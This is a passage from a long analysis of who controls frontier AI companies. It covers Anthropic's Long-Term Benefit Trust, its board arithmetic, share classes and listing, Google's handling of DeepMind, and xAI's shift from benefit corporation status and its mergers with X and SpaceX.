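The first trustees came mostly from AI safety, global health and effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited resources. Their successors are better known for work in government, national security and science. Christiano, who joined the OpenAI Foundation's board in 2026, was the only technical AI safety researcher among the nine, and the trustees did not replace him with another.

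Anthropic's prospectus still lists AI safety first among the trustees' intended areas of expertise. After reading it, Mowshowitz concluded that the trust "continues to look like a good governance body, not an AI safety body." Among its newer members with relevant experience, Cuéllar had co-led a California working group on advanced AI, and Bernanke ran the Federal Reserve during the 2008 financial crisis. People with such records may be better than a researcher at withstanding pressure from a powerful company. But judging whether a model is dangerous requires technical expertise, and the trustees have to rely on other people for that.

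When Cuéllar became a trustee, Anthropic (2026) said he planned to return to Stanford University that summer. In August he left the trust to become Anthropic's first chief global affairs officer, according to *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* (Kahn, 2026). There is no evidence that the prospect of a job affected his work as a trustee. But a rule against owning shares does not make trustees financially independent if they can go straight from supervising the company to working for it. A waiting period would help, though the designers' account does not mention one.

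The trust was also slow to use its main power, which is to elect directors. It could have elected one in autumn 2023 but did not announce its first, Jay Kreps, the head of the software company Confluent, until May 2024. It then chose Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix, and Vas Narasimhan, the head of the drug company Novartis. Anthropic did not say who chose Chris Liddell, a former finance chief of Microsoft and General Motors, but loops worked out by elimination that the trust must have chosen him.

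| Date | Seats the trust could fill | Directors it had elected |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Autumn 2023 | 1 of 5 | None |
| May 2024 | 1 of 5 | 1 |
| November 2024 | 3 of 5 | 1 |
| May 2025 | 3 of 5 | 2 |
| April 2026 | 4 of 7 | 4 |
| October 2026 | 4 of 7 | 3 |

Narasimhan's appointment in April 2026 gave the trust's directors their first board majority, 17 months after the trust became entitled to one. They lost it when Kreps resigned in May, and his seat was still empty in October.

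The charter set no deadline for appointments, and a careful search for a director can take months. But this seat mattered more than most because, while it was empty, the board had three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by stockholders, including the chief executive, Dario Amodei. The charter let Amodei break ties unless he had a conflict of interest, so the trust's directors could not outvote the others on a decision such as delaying a model. If they had tried to dismiss him, he would have lost his tie-breaking vote, but a tied vote would still have left him in office.

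Even three trust directors on a five-member board might once have been unable to decide some matters alone. Earlier versions of the charter required approval from either the investors' director or 61% of the board on matters listed in an unpublished agreement, and three of five directors is only 60%. According to loops, the charter no longer contained this rule by September 2026.

### The shareholder override

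Anthropic gave stockholders the power to change or end the trust without the trustees' consent. The company explained that few structures like this are right the first time, so there had to be a way to fix a bad one. Morley and colleagues also present this override as protection for stockholders against the trustees. That concern is reasonable because the trustees pick their own members, and trustees who used their power badly could otherwise stay for as long as they supported one another.

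The designers also wanted the trust to be difficult to remove once AI became more powerful, so they made the required majority rise over time. The charter that AI Lab Watch obtained in 2024 allowed stockholders to approve a change to the trust's rights either in a single vote or in separate votes by group.

| Approval needed | Until November 2025 | From November 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Single vote of all voting stock, apart from Class T | 75% | 85% |
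| *Or separate votes:* founders' voting common stock | Majority | 75% |
| Series A preferred stock, from Anthropic's first large funding round | Majority | 50% |
| Other voting preferred stock | Majority | 75% |

At least 75% of the directors also had to agree to amend the charter in this way. On a seven-member board that meant six directors, so at least three of the four chosen by the trust would have had to vote to weaken the trust. The trustees could also replace directors who seemed likely to do so. As far as the charter goes, the trust was strongly protected.

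Anthropic had not published the trust agreement by early October 2026, so stockholders' power to override the trust remained uncertain. In the amended charter, loops found no way for stockholders to do so, and converting the Class T share into ordinary stock required the trust's own consent. Fortune reported in June that the override still existed. If it did, it was probably in the trust agreement. Morley and colleagues wrote that the charter and the trust agreement use the same procedures for major changes, so the agreement's figure is probably also 85%. Outsiders could not check whether the agreement also requires the directors' approval. If it doesn't, stockholders could remove the trust even if every director objected.

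The founders would probably decide the outcome of any attempt to abolish the trust. The seven own similar numbers of shares, so any two of them would hold about 29% of the founders' stock, enough to defeat the separate votes. To abolish the trust over the founders' objections, investors would have to win the single vote, which owners of just over 15% of the voting stock could block.

An override would be much easier if the founders and investors were on the same side. They could unite if the trust's directors tried to dismiss Amodei, as most of OpenAI's staff and investors united behind Altman in 2023. The trust is therefore most vulnerable to an override when it tries to overrule the founders. AI Lab Watch adds that stockholders might never need to vote, because trustees who know they could lose their powers may avoid provoking a vote.

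The academic paper on the "Ben & Jerry's risk" takes the opposite view of the override. According to Fortune, it favors Anthropic's structure over OpenAI's mainly because a supermajority of investors can end the trust. Investors may accept unusual guardians more readily if they can remove them in an emergency. Both arguments can be true, since the override may make it easier to raise money and also make the trustees more timid. Publishing the agreement would have shown how easily investors could end the trust.

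### Information and directors' duties

The trustees get most of their information from the company they supervise. Their agreement with Anthropic lets them request any information or resources reasonably suited to the trust's purpose. Anthropic can refuse in some cases, for example to protect customers' confidential information or to avoid effort clearly out of proportion to the benefit.

These exceptions look sensible, but the right is useful only to trustees who know what to ask for. Shah and Fontaine run other organisations, and Stubbs is a professor. OpenAI's directors learned about ChatGPT's release from social media even though they sat on the company's board, and Anthropic's trustees are one step further away. The trustees could use their right to resources to ask for technical staff who answer only to them, which would make it harder for the company to leave them uninformed.

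Electing directors also gives the trustees only limited control. Once elected, a director has the same balancing duty as the rest of the board, and the trustees can't tell a director how to vote. They can remove one who disappoints them, but they would first need to find out what happened in the boardroom and then be willing to have a public dispute with someone they had chosen. The directors they have elected are mainly experienced executives of large companies. That experience is useful for running a business as big as Anthropic, but it gives little indication of how they would vote if safety required giving up a lot of revenue.

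### Two decisions in 2026

In February 2026 Anthropic weakened its most demanding safety promise. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, had committed it to pause if its safeguards fell behind what its models could do, regardless of what competitors did. The new version dropped that commitment. Anthropic argued that if careful developers stopped while others carried on, the least careful ones would set the pace and the world could end up less safe.

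The trust's documented role in policy changes was limited, since the board had to consult it but made the final decision. The trust had only three members at the time, Shah, Fontaine and Cuéllar. It had not yet elected a majority of the board, though it had been entitled to for more than a year. The trustees could have filled another seat and tried to restore the commitment if they had felt strongly about keeping it.

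The trustees may have agreed with the change. Anthropic's argument is serious, and trustees who must balance several interests could accept it in good faith. Or they may have disagreed but not thought the issue was worth a confrontation. Nothing they have said publicly shows which is true. Either way, the episode shows that the trust does not guarantee any particular safety commitment. Anthropic will keep its promises only as long as the board wants to, unless the trustees are prepared to change the board.

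Two months later, Anthropic gave its Claude Mythos Preview model only to selected organisations because it was so good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. The trust reportedly influenced this decision, and it had an opportunity to do so because Anthropic's policy had provided for the trustees to receive reports on a model's capabilities and safeguards before release. But the claim that they changed the outcome depends on anonymous accounts, and Anthropic's executives defended the restriction in public. Even if the accounts are accurate, the trustees gave advice that management was willing to take, which is useful but much easier than stopping a release that management wants.

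In *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question*, Sharma (2026) suggests that investors ask whether the authority to pause a release would survive a missed revenue target. The trust had not publicly faced that situation before the listing. Anthropic's revenue grew 45% in the third quarter of 2026, which Mowshowitz described as a slowdown.

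## Who controls Anthropic since its listing in 2026

Anthropic's shares began trading on Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. The Long-Term Benefit Trust kept its right to choose most of the board, and the listing gave the seven co-founders a majority of the votes on almost everything else stockholders decide. Public investors supplied more than $90 billion but got very little say in how Anthropic uses it.

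### The offering and the five share classes

Anthropic priced the 980 million Class A shares in its base offering at $83 each (Anthropic, 2026). The banks running the sale then used their option to buy another 147 million, which brought the public offering to about 6% of the company. Including the Class N stock that Anthropic sold to suppliers at the same time, the sales totaled $119.5 billion. According to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026), Anthropic expected to keep about $117 billion after fees and payments to existing holders who sold shares.

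The prospectus describes the company's governance as "novel". It has five classes of common stock.

| Class | Votes | Economic rights | Holders | When it ends |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | One per share, together 49.9% of the general vote | Full | Public investors, the co-founders and others | No expiry |
| E | Only on certain limited matters | None | Employees other than the co-founders | No expiry given on the prospectus's cover |
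| F (one share) | 50.1% of the general vote | None | Founder LLC, a company whose members are the seven co-founders | When fewer than three founders have remained in Founder LLC for 90 days |
| N | None, unless the law requires one | Same as Class A | Mainly business partners such as Amazon and Google; also the Public Benefit Fund | Generally becomes Class A on sale to an unaffiliated buyer |
| T (one share) | Elects and removes four of the seven directors | None | Long-Term Benefit Trust | No expiry |

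The general vote covers matters that go to stockholders as a whole, including shareholder proposals and the election of the three directors whom the trust doesn't choose. Classes A and N carry all the financial value, while the other three classes serve only to allocate power.

### The founders' 50.1%

Dario Amodei owned about 2% of Anthropic before the listing, one of the smallest stakes of any founder taking a company public in recent decades, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO*. With one vote per share, outside investors could easily have outvoted him and the other founders. The Class F share prevents this because it keeps 50.1% of the vote no matter how much new Class A stock Anthropic issues.

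The founders' combined share of the vote is somewhat larger than that because they also own Class A stock. They each hold about 240 million shares, which together make up roughly 9% of the company. They would have at least 54% of the general vote even if every other share could vote, and their actual share is higher because Class N shares can't.

Founder LLC's seven members decide by majority how to vote the Class F share, so any four of them can control the vote, as Wise (2026) points out in *Anthropic IPO Live*. The seven are Dario and Daniela Amodei, Tom Brown, Jack Clark, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and Christopher Olah. Ben Mann, who joined at the start in January 2021 and is often called a co-founder, is not a member. Dina (2026), in *Ben Mann is missing from the seven founders who will control Anthropic*, found his exclusion in a footnote on page 248 of the prospectus.

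If most of the founders can't agree, the Class F votes are split in the same proportion as the Class A votes, so a proposal with 70% of the Class A vote gets 70% of the total. Class A holders then decide the outcome. This is the only situation in which public investors are likely to matter, and it should be rare while the founders' group has seven members, because a yes-or-no vote among seven people produces a majority unless somebody abstains.

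The founders can keep control even if their number falls or they give away shares. If only three remained in Founder LLC, two of them could direct 50.1% of the general vote. Lichtenberg reports that a co-founder could give away 98% of their stock and still have a say over the Class F share.

Dina reports that each founder can also name a confidential, ranked list of successors. If successors count towards the minimum of three, the Class F share could outlast all the founders, and investors would not know in advance who would control it. Lichtenberg counts only the seven founders, in which case the share must eventually disappear.

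Class A holders would then control the general vote, but they would still elect only three directors and would have to wait longer to replace them. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report, explains that the board would divide into three groups serving staggered three-year terms, which companies once widely used to discourage hostile takeovers. Most large US companies have since moved to annual elections. The trust would become by far the most powerful body at Anthropic, because its Class T share has no end date.

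The filing also covers the case where someone outside the trust acquires the Class T share. The directors would still have to follow the charter's public benefit provisions, but the new holder could choose most of the directors who interpret them.

### Counting votes on the board

The founders' majority among stockholders does not give them a majority of the board. Before the listing, loops listed Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and Yasmin Razavi, the investors' representative, in the three seats the trust does not control. The founders now have enough votes to decide who fills those seats. If the trust's four directors vote together, they can outvote the other three on any board decision, including the choice of chief executive or the release of a model.

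The trust needs additional approval for one of the four seats, according to Zinner, who cites the final prospectus. The board's nominating committee and an employee vote using Class E stock can block the trust's choice of this "designated" director or its attempt to remove one. The trust therefore controls only three of the seven seats on its own, the same number as the founders.

The table shows what happens when the trust's other three directors want to delay a model and the founders' three don't.

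| Designated director | For the delay | Against | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Supports the delay | 4 | 3 | The board delays the model |
| Opposes the delay | 3 | 4 | The release goes ahead |
| Seat is empty | 3 | 3 | Tie |

The charter in force in September let Amodei break most ties. If the listing charter kept that rule, an empty designated seat would help the founders as much as a friendly director would, so blocking the trust's candidate could be enough to win a disputed vote. The power to block a removal matters when the trust has lost confidence in a designated director already on the board.

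This makes the nominating committee more important than its name suggests. Nasdaq normally expects such a committee to be independent of management. Anthropic is exempt because the trust's power to elect most directors makes the company a "controlled company" under the exchange's rules, KSL reports. Anthropic has used the exemption to put Daniela Amodei, its president and one of its seven founders, on the committee, which gives her a role in checking the trust.

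The employees' role is harder to predict. In September, Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026) described the planned employee stock as a tie-breaker on some corporate issues. After reading the October filing, Mowshowitz concluded that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. That would formalize the kind of power OpenAI's staff used in 2023, when nearly all of them sided with Altman and the directors gave way. Anthropic's employees also own stock and work for the founders they would be asked to support.

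Employees might not always support the founders. Many joined Anthropic because of its stated concern for safety, and a vote lets them resist a trust that has started to neglect safety. An employee vote is probably most useful against bad trustees and least useful when the trustees are right but management is popular.

Neither the founders nor the trust can make every decision alone. The founders can't use their stockholder votes to dismiss a chief executive or order a model's release, because those decisions belong to the board. The trust's directors could approve a sale of the company, but the founders could vote it down. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) notes that, under the prospectus, the trustees have no authority over strategy or day-to-day management. They can influence the company only by advising it and choosing directors.

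The directors the trustees have chosen hold some important posts. Narasimhan and Liddell make up the board's safety and risk committee, and Hastings is the lead independent director. These posts give the directors better access to information about risks than the trustees have, but the directors would still need a fourth vote to act on it over the founders' objections.

### The Public Benefit Fund and the founders' pledges

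Anthropic put 846.8 million Class N shares, about 5% of the company, into a Public Benefit Fund. The shares were worth about $70 billion at the offer price and roughly $100 billion at the 4 December price. Lichtenberg calls the fund Anthropic's own, which suggests the board has the final say over its spending unless the fund's terms give that power to someone else.

The Public Benefit Fund is much smaller than the OpenAI Foundation's stake in OpenAI Group, which was worth roughly $275 billion in November. The Foundation appoints OpenAI Group's directors, but the fund's shares carry no general votes, so whoever directs the fund can spend its money but has no power over how Anthropic develops AI and can't hold the company to its mission. Like the Foundation, the fund has more to give away when the share price is high.

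Anthropic's seven founders have pledged to give away 80% of their equity, or about 1.3 billion shares, worth $112 billion at the offer price. This would leave them with about 340 million shares in total, less than 2% of the company, but they would still control a majority of the general vote through Class F.

Economists who study companies with several share classes often worry about the gap between control and ownership, because people who control a company but own little of it bear only a small part of the cost of their mistakes. At an ordinary company, this is a strong argument against letting founders keep control after they have given up most of their stock. The concern also applies to Anthropic, but founders with less money at stake may find it easier to give up profit for safety.

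### Investors that are also suppliers

Amazon and Google own far more of Anthropic than its founders do. Zinner reports that, according to the final prospectus, Amazon holds 14.6% and Google 13.4% after the listing, before counting the banks' extra shares. At the offer price, these stakes were worth about $215 billion and $200 billion. Both companies hold Class N stock, which gives them no general votes even though they have more than a quarter of the economic value between them.

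They also rent computing power to Anthropic. Google had already agreed to provide up to another $20 billion of financing on certain conditions, and its purchase of about $10 billion of new shares in November reduced that to $10 billion. AMD's $2.5 billion purchase likewise counted towards an earlier commitment to buy up to $5 billion of stock as Anthropic received and installed AMD's chips. Anthropic got about $12.5 billion sooner and without the conditions, but gave up the right to ask for the same amount later.

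Broadcom supplies computing equipment, has offered to lend Anthropic money to help pay the rent on that equipment, and bought about $1 billion of Anthropic stock on 20 November. If Anthropic borrows, Broadcom will collect interest on money that comes back to it as payment for its own equipment. The arrangement works well for both companies while Anthropic grows, but if growth stopped, Broadcom could lose as a supplier, lender and shareholder at once.

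These companies' contracts give them rights that their shares don't. The rights cover when Anthropic can draw on promised financing, which delivery milestones release more of it, and what happens if Anthropic doesn't pay its rent. Zinner adds that these rights aren't evidence that any supplier has used them to pressure Anthropic.

The offering probably made financial pressure from suppliers less effective for a while. Anthropic has roughly $900 billion of commitments, nearly all for computing, but only about $70.7 billion falls due in the year after 30 September 2026. The $117 billion it kept from the share sales more than covers that, so for at least the next year Anthropic could still pay if a supplier withheld financing. A supplier could still delay chips, which are harder to replace than financing.

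The suppliers can't gain votes by holding their Class N shares until the founders leave, because the shares generally become Class A only when an unaffiliated buyer acquires them. Amazon, for example, could sell its stake to unaffiliated investors, who would then have votes.

### The argument over founder control

Anthropic says in the prospectus that its founders are "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". The practical case for keeping them in control is that safety can be expensive, and shareholders who dislike the expense can usually elect new directors, back a hostile bidder, or threaten to do either until management gives in.

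In *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026), an Associated Press analysis published by ABC News, Berkeley law professor Stavros Gadinis used Musk's takeover of Twitter as an example of a bid that directors could not refuse. Musk offered so much more than their advisers thought the company was worth that Twitter's directors would have breached their duties by refusing, even if they had thought he was the wrong person to run a public forum. Directors of a public benefit corporation like Anthropic can weigh considerations other than price. Anthropic's founders are a second barrier to a takeover, because no bidder can win a merger vote without them.

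The protection applies to any decision the founders support, so it would shield the board whether it held back a dangerous model or released it. In February 2026, before Class F existed, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause even if competitors did not. Had the founders already held 50.1% of the vote, they could have made the same change with even less reason to worry about objections.

Founder control also does not remove competitive pressure. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as saying that Anthropic's core business plan is to use AI to improve AI, a process known as recursive self-improvement, and that the company expects to lose to its rivals if the plan fails. If the founders believe this, they have a strong reason to hurry, even though their votes can protect them from impatient shareholders.

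Critics of the structure mainly worry that so few people can correct the founders if they make a serious mistake. The prospectus warns Class A holders that they generally can't affect the result of a stockholder vote or a director election, "regardless of how they vote". Public investors can still sell their shares, and one with $2 million of stock can sue over the balance between profit and mission. Neither option does much for people who own no shares, so they have to rely on the trustees.

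In *Who Has the Power to Stop an AI Company?*, Stokel-Walker (2026) quotes Kevin Frazier, a University of Texas legal scholar, who calls the choice of five trustees "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". Frazier also found no explicit rule in the prospectus requiring management to leave decisions about releasing a dangerous model to the board. Under ordinary company law, the board could still step in if it learned about the problem in time, but unless it did, the decision would stay with executives.

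Public benefit is a weak standard. Experts interviewed by the Associated Press said Anthropic has wide leeway to decide how to measure whether it is helping society. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University said the real test would come "if and when the question of public benefit becomes costly". Other listed public benefit corporations, such as the eyewear company Warby Parker and the insurer Lemonade, offer little precedent because they are far smaller and none of them says its product might endanger humanity.

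The two cases are compatible. Founder control makes it more likely that Anthropic can afford a costly safety decision its leaders want, but less likely that anyone can force such a decision on leaders who don't want it. Which effect matters more depends on whether the main danger is impatient investors or the founders' own choices. The record so far gives more reason to worry about the founders' choices, because investors have mostly bought whatever Anthropic offered them, while its own leaders retreated from the promise to pause.

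### "Not a safe AI company"

On 18 November, the day before trading began, a statement organised by the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, called Anthropic "not a safe AI company". It accused Anthropic of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organisers also cited the February policy change. Signers included the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the psychologist Steven Pinker and the AI safety campaigner Max Tegmark, according to The Next Web article "Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO" (November 2026). The Center for AI Safety's newsletter "AISN #86" (November 2026) reported more than 1,000 signatures by 24 November.

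The charge of inconsistency has force because Anthropic's prospectus seems to support both parts of it. Lichtenberg notes that the filing warns of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", and Mowshowitz found in it that the business depends on self-improvement. Anthropic usually argues that dangerous AI is coming anyway and that careful developers should be among the leaders, and it defended the February change in much the same way. This argument may be right, but it would justify continuing in almost any circumstances short of an agreement among all the leading developers.

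The number of signatures is weaker evidence than the statement's argument. The signers ranged from safety researchers to accelerationists, who want AI to advance faster, and the two groups probably want different things from Anthropic. Outside opinion also has little power under the new structure, since four founders could have defeated a resolution based on the statement even if every public shareholder had supported it.

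### The training delay of November 2026

Twelve days after the statement, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January. Pretraining is the long and expensive first stage, in which a model learns from large amounts of data. In "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2" (November 2026), he said no incident had prompted the decision, and that the company would use the time to improve security and alignment while continuing smaller-scale research.

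He also announced that Anthropic has paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. As an experiment, the company will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research that makes AI more capable.

The delay went further than the prospectus had suggested. A month earlier, Mowshowitz had concluded from the prospectus that Anthropic would not slow down on its own and wanted any slowdown to apply to the whole industry. The delay is modest, but Anthropic began it without waiting for its competitors, which is some evidence that its leaders will make some sacrifices for safety after a listing.

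The cost is hard to measure. Anthropic's computing commitments for the year come to about $8 billion every six weeks, which is roughly what it would lose if all the equipment sat idle. Most of it won't, because Anthropic can use the same machines to serve customers and run smaller experiments. Investors did not seem alarmed. The shares had fallen below $83 within a week of the listing, according to "Is Anthropic's IPO a boom or a bust?" (Terrats, Fortune, December 2026), but four days after the announcement they were about 45% above that price. Many other things could explain the rise, and investors may have thought six weeks too short to matter.

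Forecasters at the AI Futures Project, a research group that models AI progress, thought much the same about the benefit. In "Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'" (December 2026), they estimated that the six-week training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of 2 to 3 days, or about 5% to 7% of the delay. It is plausible that capabilities would be delayed much less than training, since Anthropic's smaller experiments continue and other companies haven't stopped.

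The delay could still be useful despite the forecast. The forecast estimates when dangerous capabilities will arrive, while Anthropic's stated aim was to be better prepared for them. Six weeks of security work could prevent a theft of the next model even if rivals reached the same capabilities on nearly the same date. Whether it does depends on what Anthropic finishes by January, and outsiders would need to see specific results to judge that.

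The six-week delay does not show whether the trust's directors could impose a delay that the founders opposed, because Amodei announced it himself and he belongs to the group with the majority of stockholder votes. Founder control may have made the decision easier, but the directors of most companies could postpone a project by six weeks without fear of losing their jobs.

The pause on general releases could be more demanding because it has no fixed end date. Customers who want the newest model can buy one from OpenAI or Google in the meantime. If the filters take longer than expected and Anthropic starts to lose business, its leaders will have to choose between continuing the pause and protecting revenue, with $900 billion of commitments still to pay.

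## Google DeepMind and xAI, labs inside founder-controlled companies

Google DeepMind and xAI have nothing like the OpenAI Foundation or Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust. Each started out with some protection for its mission, but neither protection lasted. Google promised DeepMind's founders an ethics board when it bought their company, and Musk set up xAI as a benefit corporation.

### The conditions on Google's purchase of DeepMind

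Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010 to build AGI. Google bought it in January 2014 for a reported $400 million to $650 million. Google offered money and computing power, and the founders negotiated conditions on the sale.

The main one was a contract called the Ethics and Safety Review Agreement, which Google and DeepMind signed the year before the purchase. *DeepMind and Google*, Hodson's 2019 article in The Economist's magazine 1843, described it. According to a summary by 9to5Google, the agreement prevented Google from unilaterally taking control of DeepMind's intellectual property. It also gave an ethics board sole control of any AGI that DeepMind built, "whenever it may be created".

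This was a very unusual promise for a buyer to make, but it had serious weaknesses. The board's control applied only to AGI, so it may never have had power over anything DeepMind built. Google and DeepMind also kept the members' names secret, so outsiders could not ask them what they were doing. And once Google owned DeepMind, it controlled the other party to the contract. A wholly owned subsidiary is badly placed to enforce a contract against its parent, whereas a charity or a trust with its own share class can refuse to give up its rights.

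DeepMind's founders had wanted a board to limit Google's control of their technology. Singh (2021), in *What's going on at Google's AI unit called DeepMind?*, reports that an ethics board made up mostly of Google executives would review DeepMind's work instead.

### The failed bid for independence

DeepMind's leaders spent years seeking a more independent legal structure. One option was a partial spin-out that would have made DeepMind a separate company with Google as a part owner. Another was a legal form that nonprofits use, with no shareholders entitled to the profits. The founders thought no single company should control AI as powerful as they hoped to build, according to *DeepMind reportedly lost a yearslong bid to win more independence from Google*, an account of a Wall Street Journal investigation by Parmy Olson.

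Google ended the talks in April 2021. According to the same account, the reason was financial. Google was covering DeepMind's large losses and wanted to earn something from DeepMind's researchers. Either proposal would have given Google less say over a lab that still needed its money, and the nonprofit form would also have removed Google's claim to future profits.

Microsoft had accepted a similar bargain in 2019, when it agreed to invest $1 billion in OpenAI without getting control. But Microsoft was buying into an existing structure, while Google would have had to give up control it had bought seven years earlier. It's much easier to reserve power for a guardian before investors arrive than to get it back from an owner who has all of it. Anthropic's founders also acted early, writing the idea of their trust into the company's first investment documents.

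### Who can stop a release at Google DeepMind

In April 2023, five months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other leading AI lab. Google DeepMind describes the result as "a single, focused team" under Hassabis. Alphabet owned both labs, so the merger needed no outside approval.

The lab's internal Responsibility and Safety Council reviews its research and projects. Two of the lab's executives, Lila Ibrahim and Helen King, chair the council, according to Google DeepMind's *Responsibility & Safety*. The council may well catch problems that an outside board would miss, because its leaders know the work, but they answer to the management that wants the products released. Hassabis, Alphabet's board, and Sundar Pichai, who runs Google and Alphabet, can each hold back a model. No one outside the company has a similar power, and none of these people has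 a legal duty to put the mission before profit.

Alphabet's board, in turn, depends on founders Larry Page and Sergey Brin because of how the company's share classes divide the votes. The table uses approximate share counts from early 2025.

| Alphabet class | Votes per share | Shares | Portion of all shares | Portion of votes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 1 | 5.8 billion | 48% | 40% |
| B | 10 | 0.86 billion | 7% | 60% |
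| C | None | 5.5 billion | 45% | None |

Page and Brin own most of the Class B stock, which gives them slightly more than half of the total vote. They can therefore elect the whole board even if every other shareholder objects. Alphabet can pay staff or buy companies with non-voting Class C shares, which helps the two founders keep their majority because issuing these shares doesn't dilute anyone's votes.

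Page and Brin could use their voting control to protect a cautious lab from impatient investors, as Anthropic's founders say they will do at their own company. But Alphabet's structure doesn't commit them to doing so, and Google refused to give DeepMind independence while they had that control.

### How xAI stopped being a benefit corporation

Musk founded xAI in Nevada in 2023 as a for-profit benefit corporation, the state's version of a public benefit corporation. Its stated purpose was to have a "material positive impact" on society and the environment as a whole. The Decoder reported that Nevada law would require a yearly outside assessment and a public report on the company's impact.

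This was never a strong constraint. The purpose was broad enough to fit almost any business, and it did not mention AI. As Gizmodo explained, shareholders could enforce it through a "benefit enforcement proceeding", but xAI had few shareholders and many had invested because of Musk. Investors in X, his social media company, were due to receive 25% of xAI.

xAI then dropped the status without announcing it. CNBC reported in August 2025, using Nevada state records, that the status had ended by 9 May 2024. The change needed shareholders' approval, but xAI was private and outsiders don't know how anyone besides Musk voted. For 15 months the public had no reason to think anything had changed. During that time, in November 2024, xAI joined Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI over its own move away from a nonprofit structure.

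### Two mergers with Musk on both sides

In March 2025 xAI bought X with shares. Harici reports that the deal valued xAI at $80 billion and X at $33 billion, so X's owners received about 29% of the combined company (33 ÷ 113). In February 2026 SpaceX bought xAI, also with shares. Bloomberg's *Musk’s SpaceX Combines With xAI at $1.25 Trillion Valuation* (2026) put SpaceX at $1 trillion and xAI at $250 billion, more than double the xAI group's valuation ten months earlier.

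Musk was on both sides of each deal. He was a shareholder, director and officer of both xAI and X, and he led SpaceX. SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) accounts for both mergers as transactions "between entities under common control". This accounting treatment is routine, but it also means that no independent buyer and seller bargained over the price.

The price matters a great deal to everyone else in a share exchange. If xAI had been worth $150 billion in February 2026, its owners would have been due 13% of the combined company (150 ÷ 1,150), but the deal gave them 20%. That would have transferred about $80 billion from SpaceX's other owners to xAI's. If xAI had been worth more than $250 billion, its owners would have lost out instead. An investor with the same percentage of both companies would neither gain nor lose, but anyone who owned only one of them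 was relying on Musk to set a fair price.

Public companies usually handle this problem with a committee of independent directors, outside advisers, an opinion that the price is fair, a shareholder vote, and full disclosure of what the board discussed, according to The D&O Diary (2026), a blog about directors' legal risks. The blog also quotes the columnist Matt Levine's prediction that somebody would dislike such a merger and sue. A lawyer at Gibson Dunn (2026), the firm that advised SpaceX, said the team had to "tackle related party transaction issues". Because both companies were private, the public could not see how the team did this.

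Musk had combined his businesses before. Fortune (2026) cites Tesla's purchase of SolarCity, a solar company that Musk chaired and his cousins had founded. Tesla shareholders sued, and Delaware's courts eventually ruled for Musk because the price was fair. A deal can therefore be good despite a conflict of interest, but in SolarCity's case investors could challenge it in court.

The terms of the SpaceX merger were generous to xAI's shareholders, at least in hindsight. Shareholders received 0.1433 SpaceX shares for each xAI share, and some executives could take $75.46 in cash instead, according to Domain-b's *SpaceX Acquires xAI in Record-Setting $1.25 Trillion Deal*. SpaceX later split each of its shares into five, so each xAI share became 0.7165 SpaceX shares. At the June listing price of $135, these were worth $96.73, 28% more than the cash price four months earlier.

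Tesla's shareholders benefited too. Tesla had surprised them in January by disclosing a $2 billion investment in xAI. By May the company owned about 19 million SpaceX shares, worth $2.6 billion at the listing price.

The exchange let xAI's investors put off paying tax until they sold their shares. SpaceX kept xAI as a subsidiary, which should stop xAI's old legal liabilities from automatically becoming SpaceX's own, a corporate lawyer told NDTV. But SpaceX or one of its subsidiaries voluntarily guarantees three equipment leases under which xAI's business will pay about $20.2 billion to Valor Equity Partners. Valor's founder and chief executive, Antonio Gracias, sits on SpaceX's board. Leasing from a director's firm is legal, and the terms may be good, but the leases give Gracias a large business interest in xAI's expansion while he helps supervise Musk.

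### The June 2026 listing

SpaceX sold about 556 million shares at $135 each and began trading on Nasdaq on 12 June 2026. The sale raised $75 billion and valued the company at $1.77 trillion, according to Xinhua's *SpaceX to debut on Nasdaq at 1.77 trln USD valuation* (2026). Buyers got about 4% of the company.

Musk held 85.1% of the votes before the sale, Axios reports. The Next Web (2026) calls SpaceX's dual-class structure more extreme than is typical at large technology companies. The difference is Musk's far larger share of the total vote, since Alphabet's founders also have ten votes per share. Class B holders, voting separately, also elect 51% of SpaceX's directors, rounded up, or five on a board of nine. Musk could therefore keep control of the board even if his share of the overall vote fell below half, as long as he still held most of the Class B stock.

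The bylaws make it unusually hard for other shareholders to object:

- **Lawsuits on the company's behalf.** Shareholders need 3% of the stock to bring one, or about $53 billion at the listing price. At Anthropic, $2 million of stock is enough to sue over the balance between profit and mission.
- **Class actions and juries.** Shareholders give up jury trials, and can't join their claims together unless SpaceX agrees.
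- **Proposals.** A shareholder needs $1 million of stock or 3% of the voting shares, held for at least six months, and must solicit holders of 67% of the voting power. With Musk's votes so large, nobody can reach 67% without soliciting Musk.
- **Conflicts of interest.** Under Texas law, shareholders who challenge a deal because a director had a personal interest in it must prove fraud, intentional misconduct, a knowing breach of the law or an act beyond the company's powers.

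These rules tend to discourage lawsuits, which The D&O Diary had expected to become more likely once public investors held shares. A future merger between SpaceX and another of Musk's companies would get more publicity than the February deal did, but shareholders who thought the price unfair would struggle to get a court to hear their case.

SpaceX describes xAI's chatbot, Grok, as a "truth-seeking" system that will help humanity understand the universe. SpaceX is an ordinary Texas corporation, so Musk can change this product aim, and no director has a separate duty to pursue it.

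### Whether a rich parent can protect a lab

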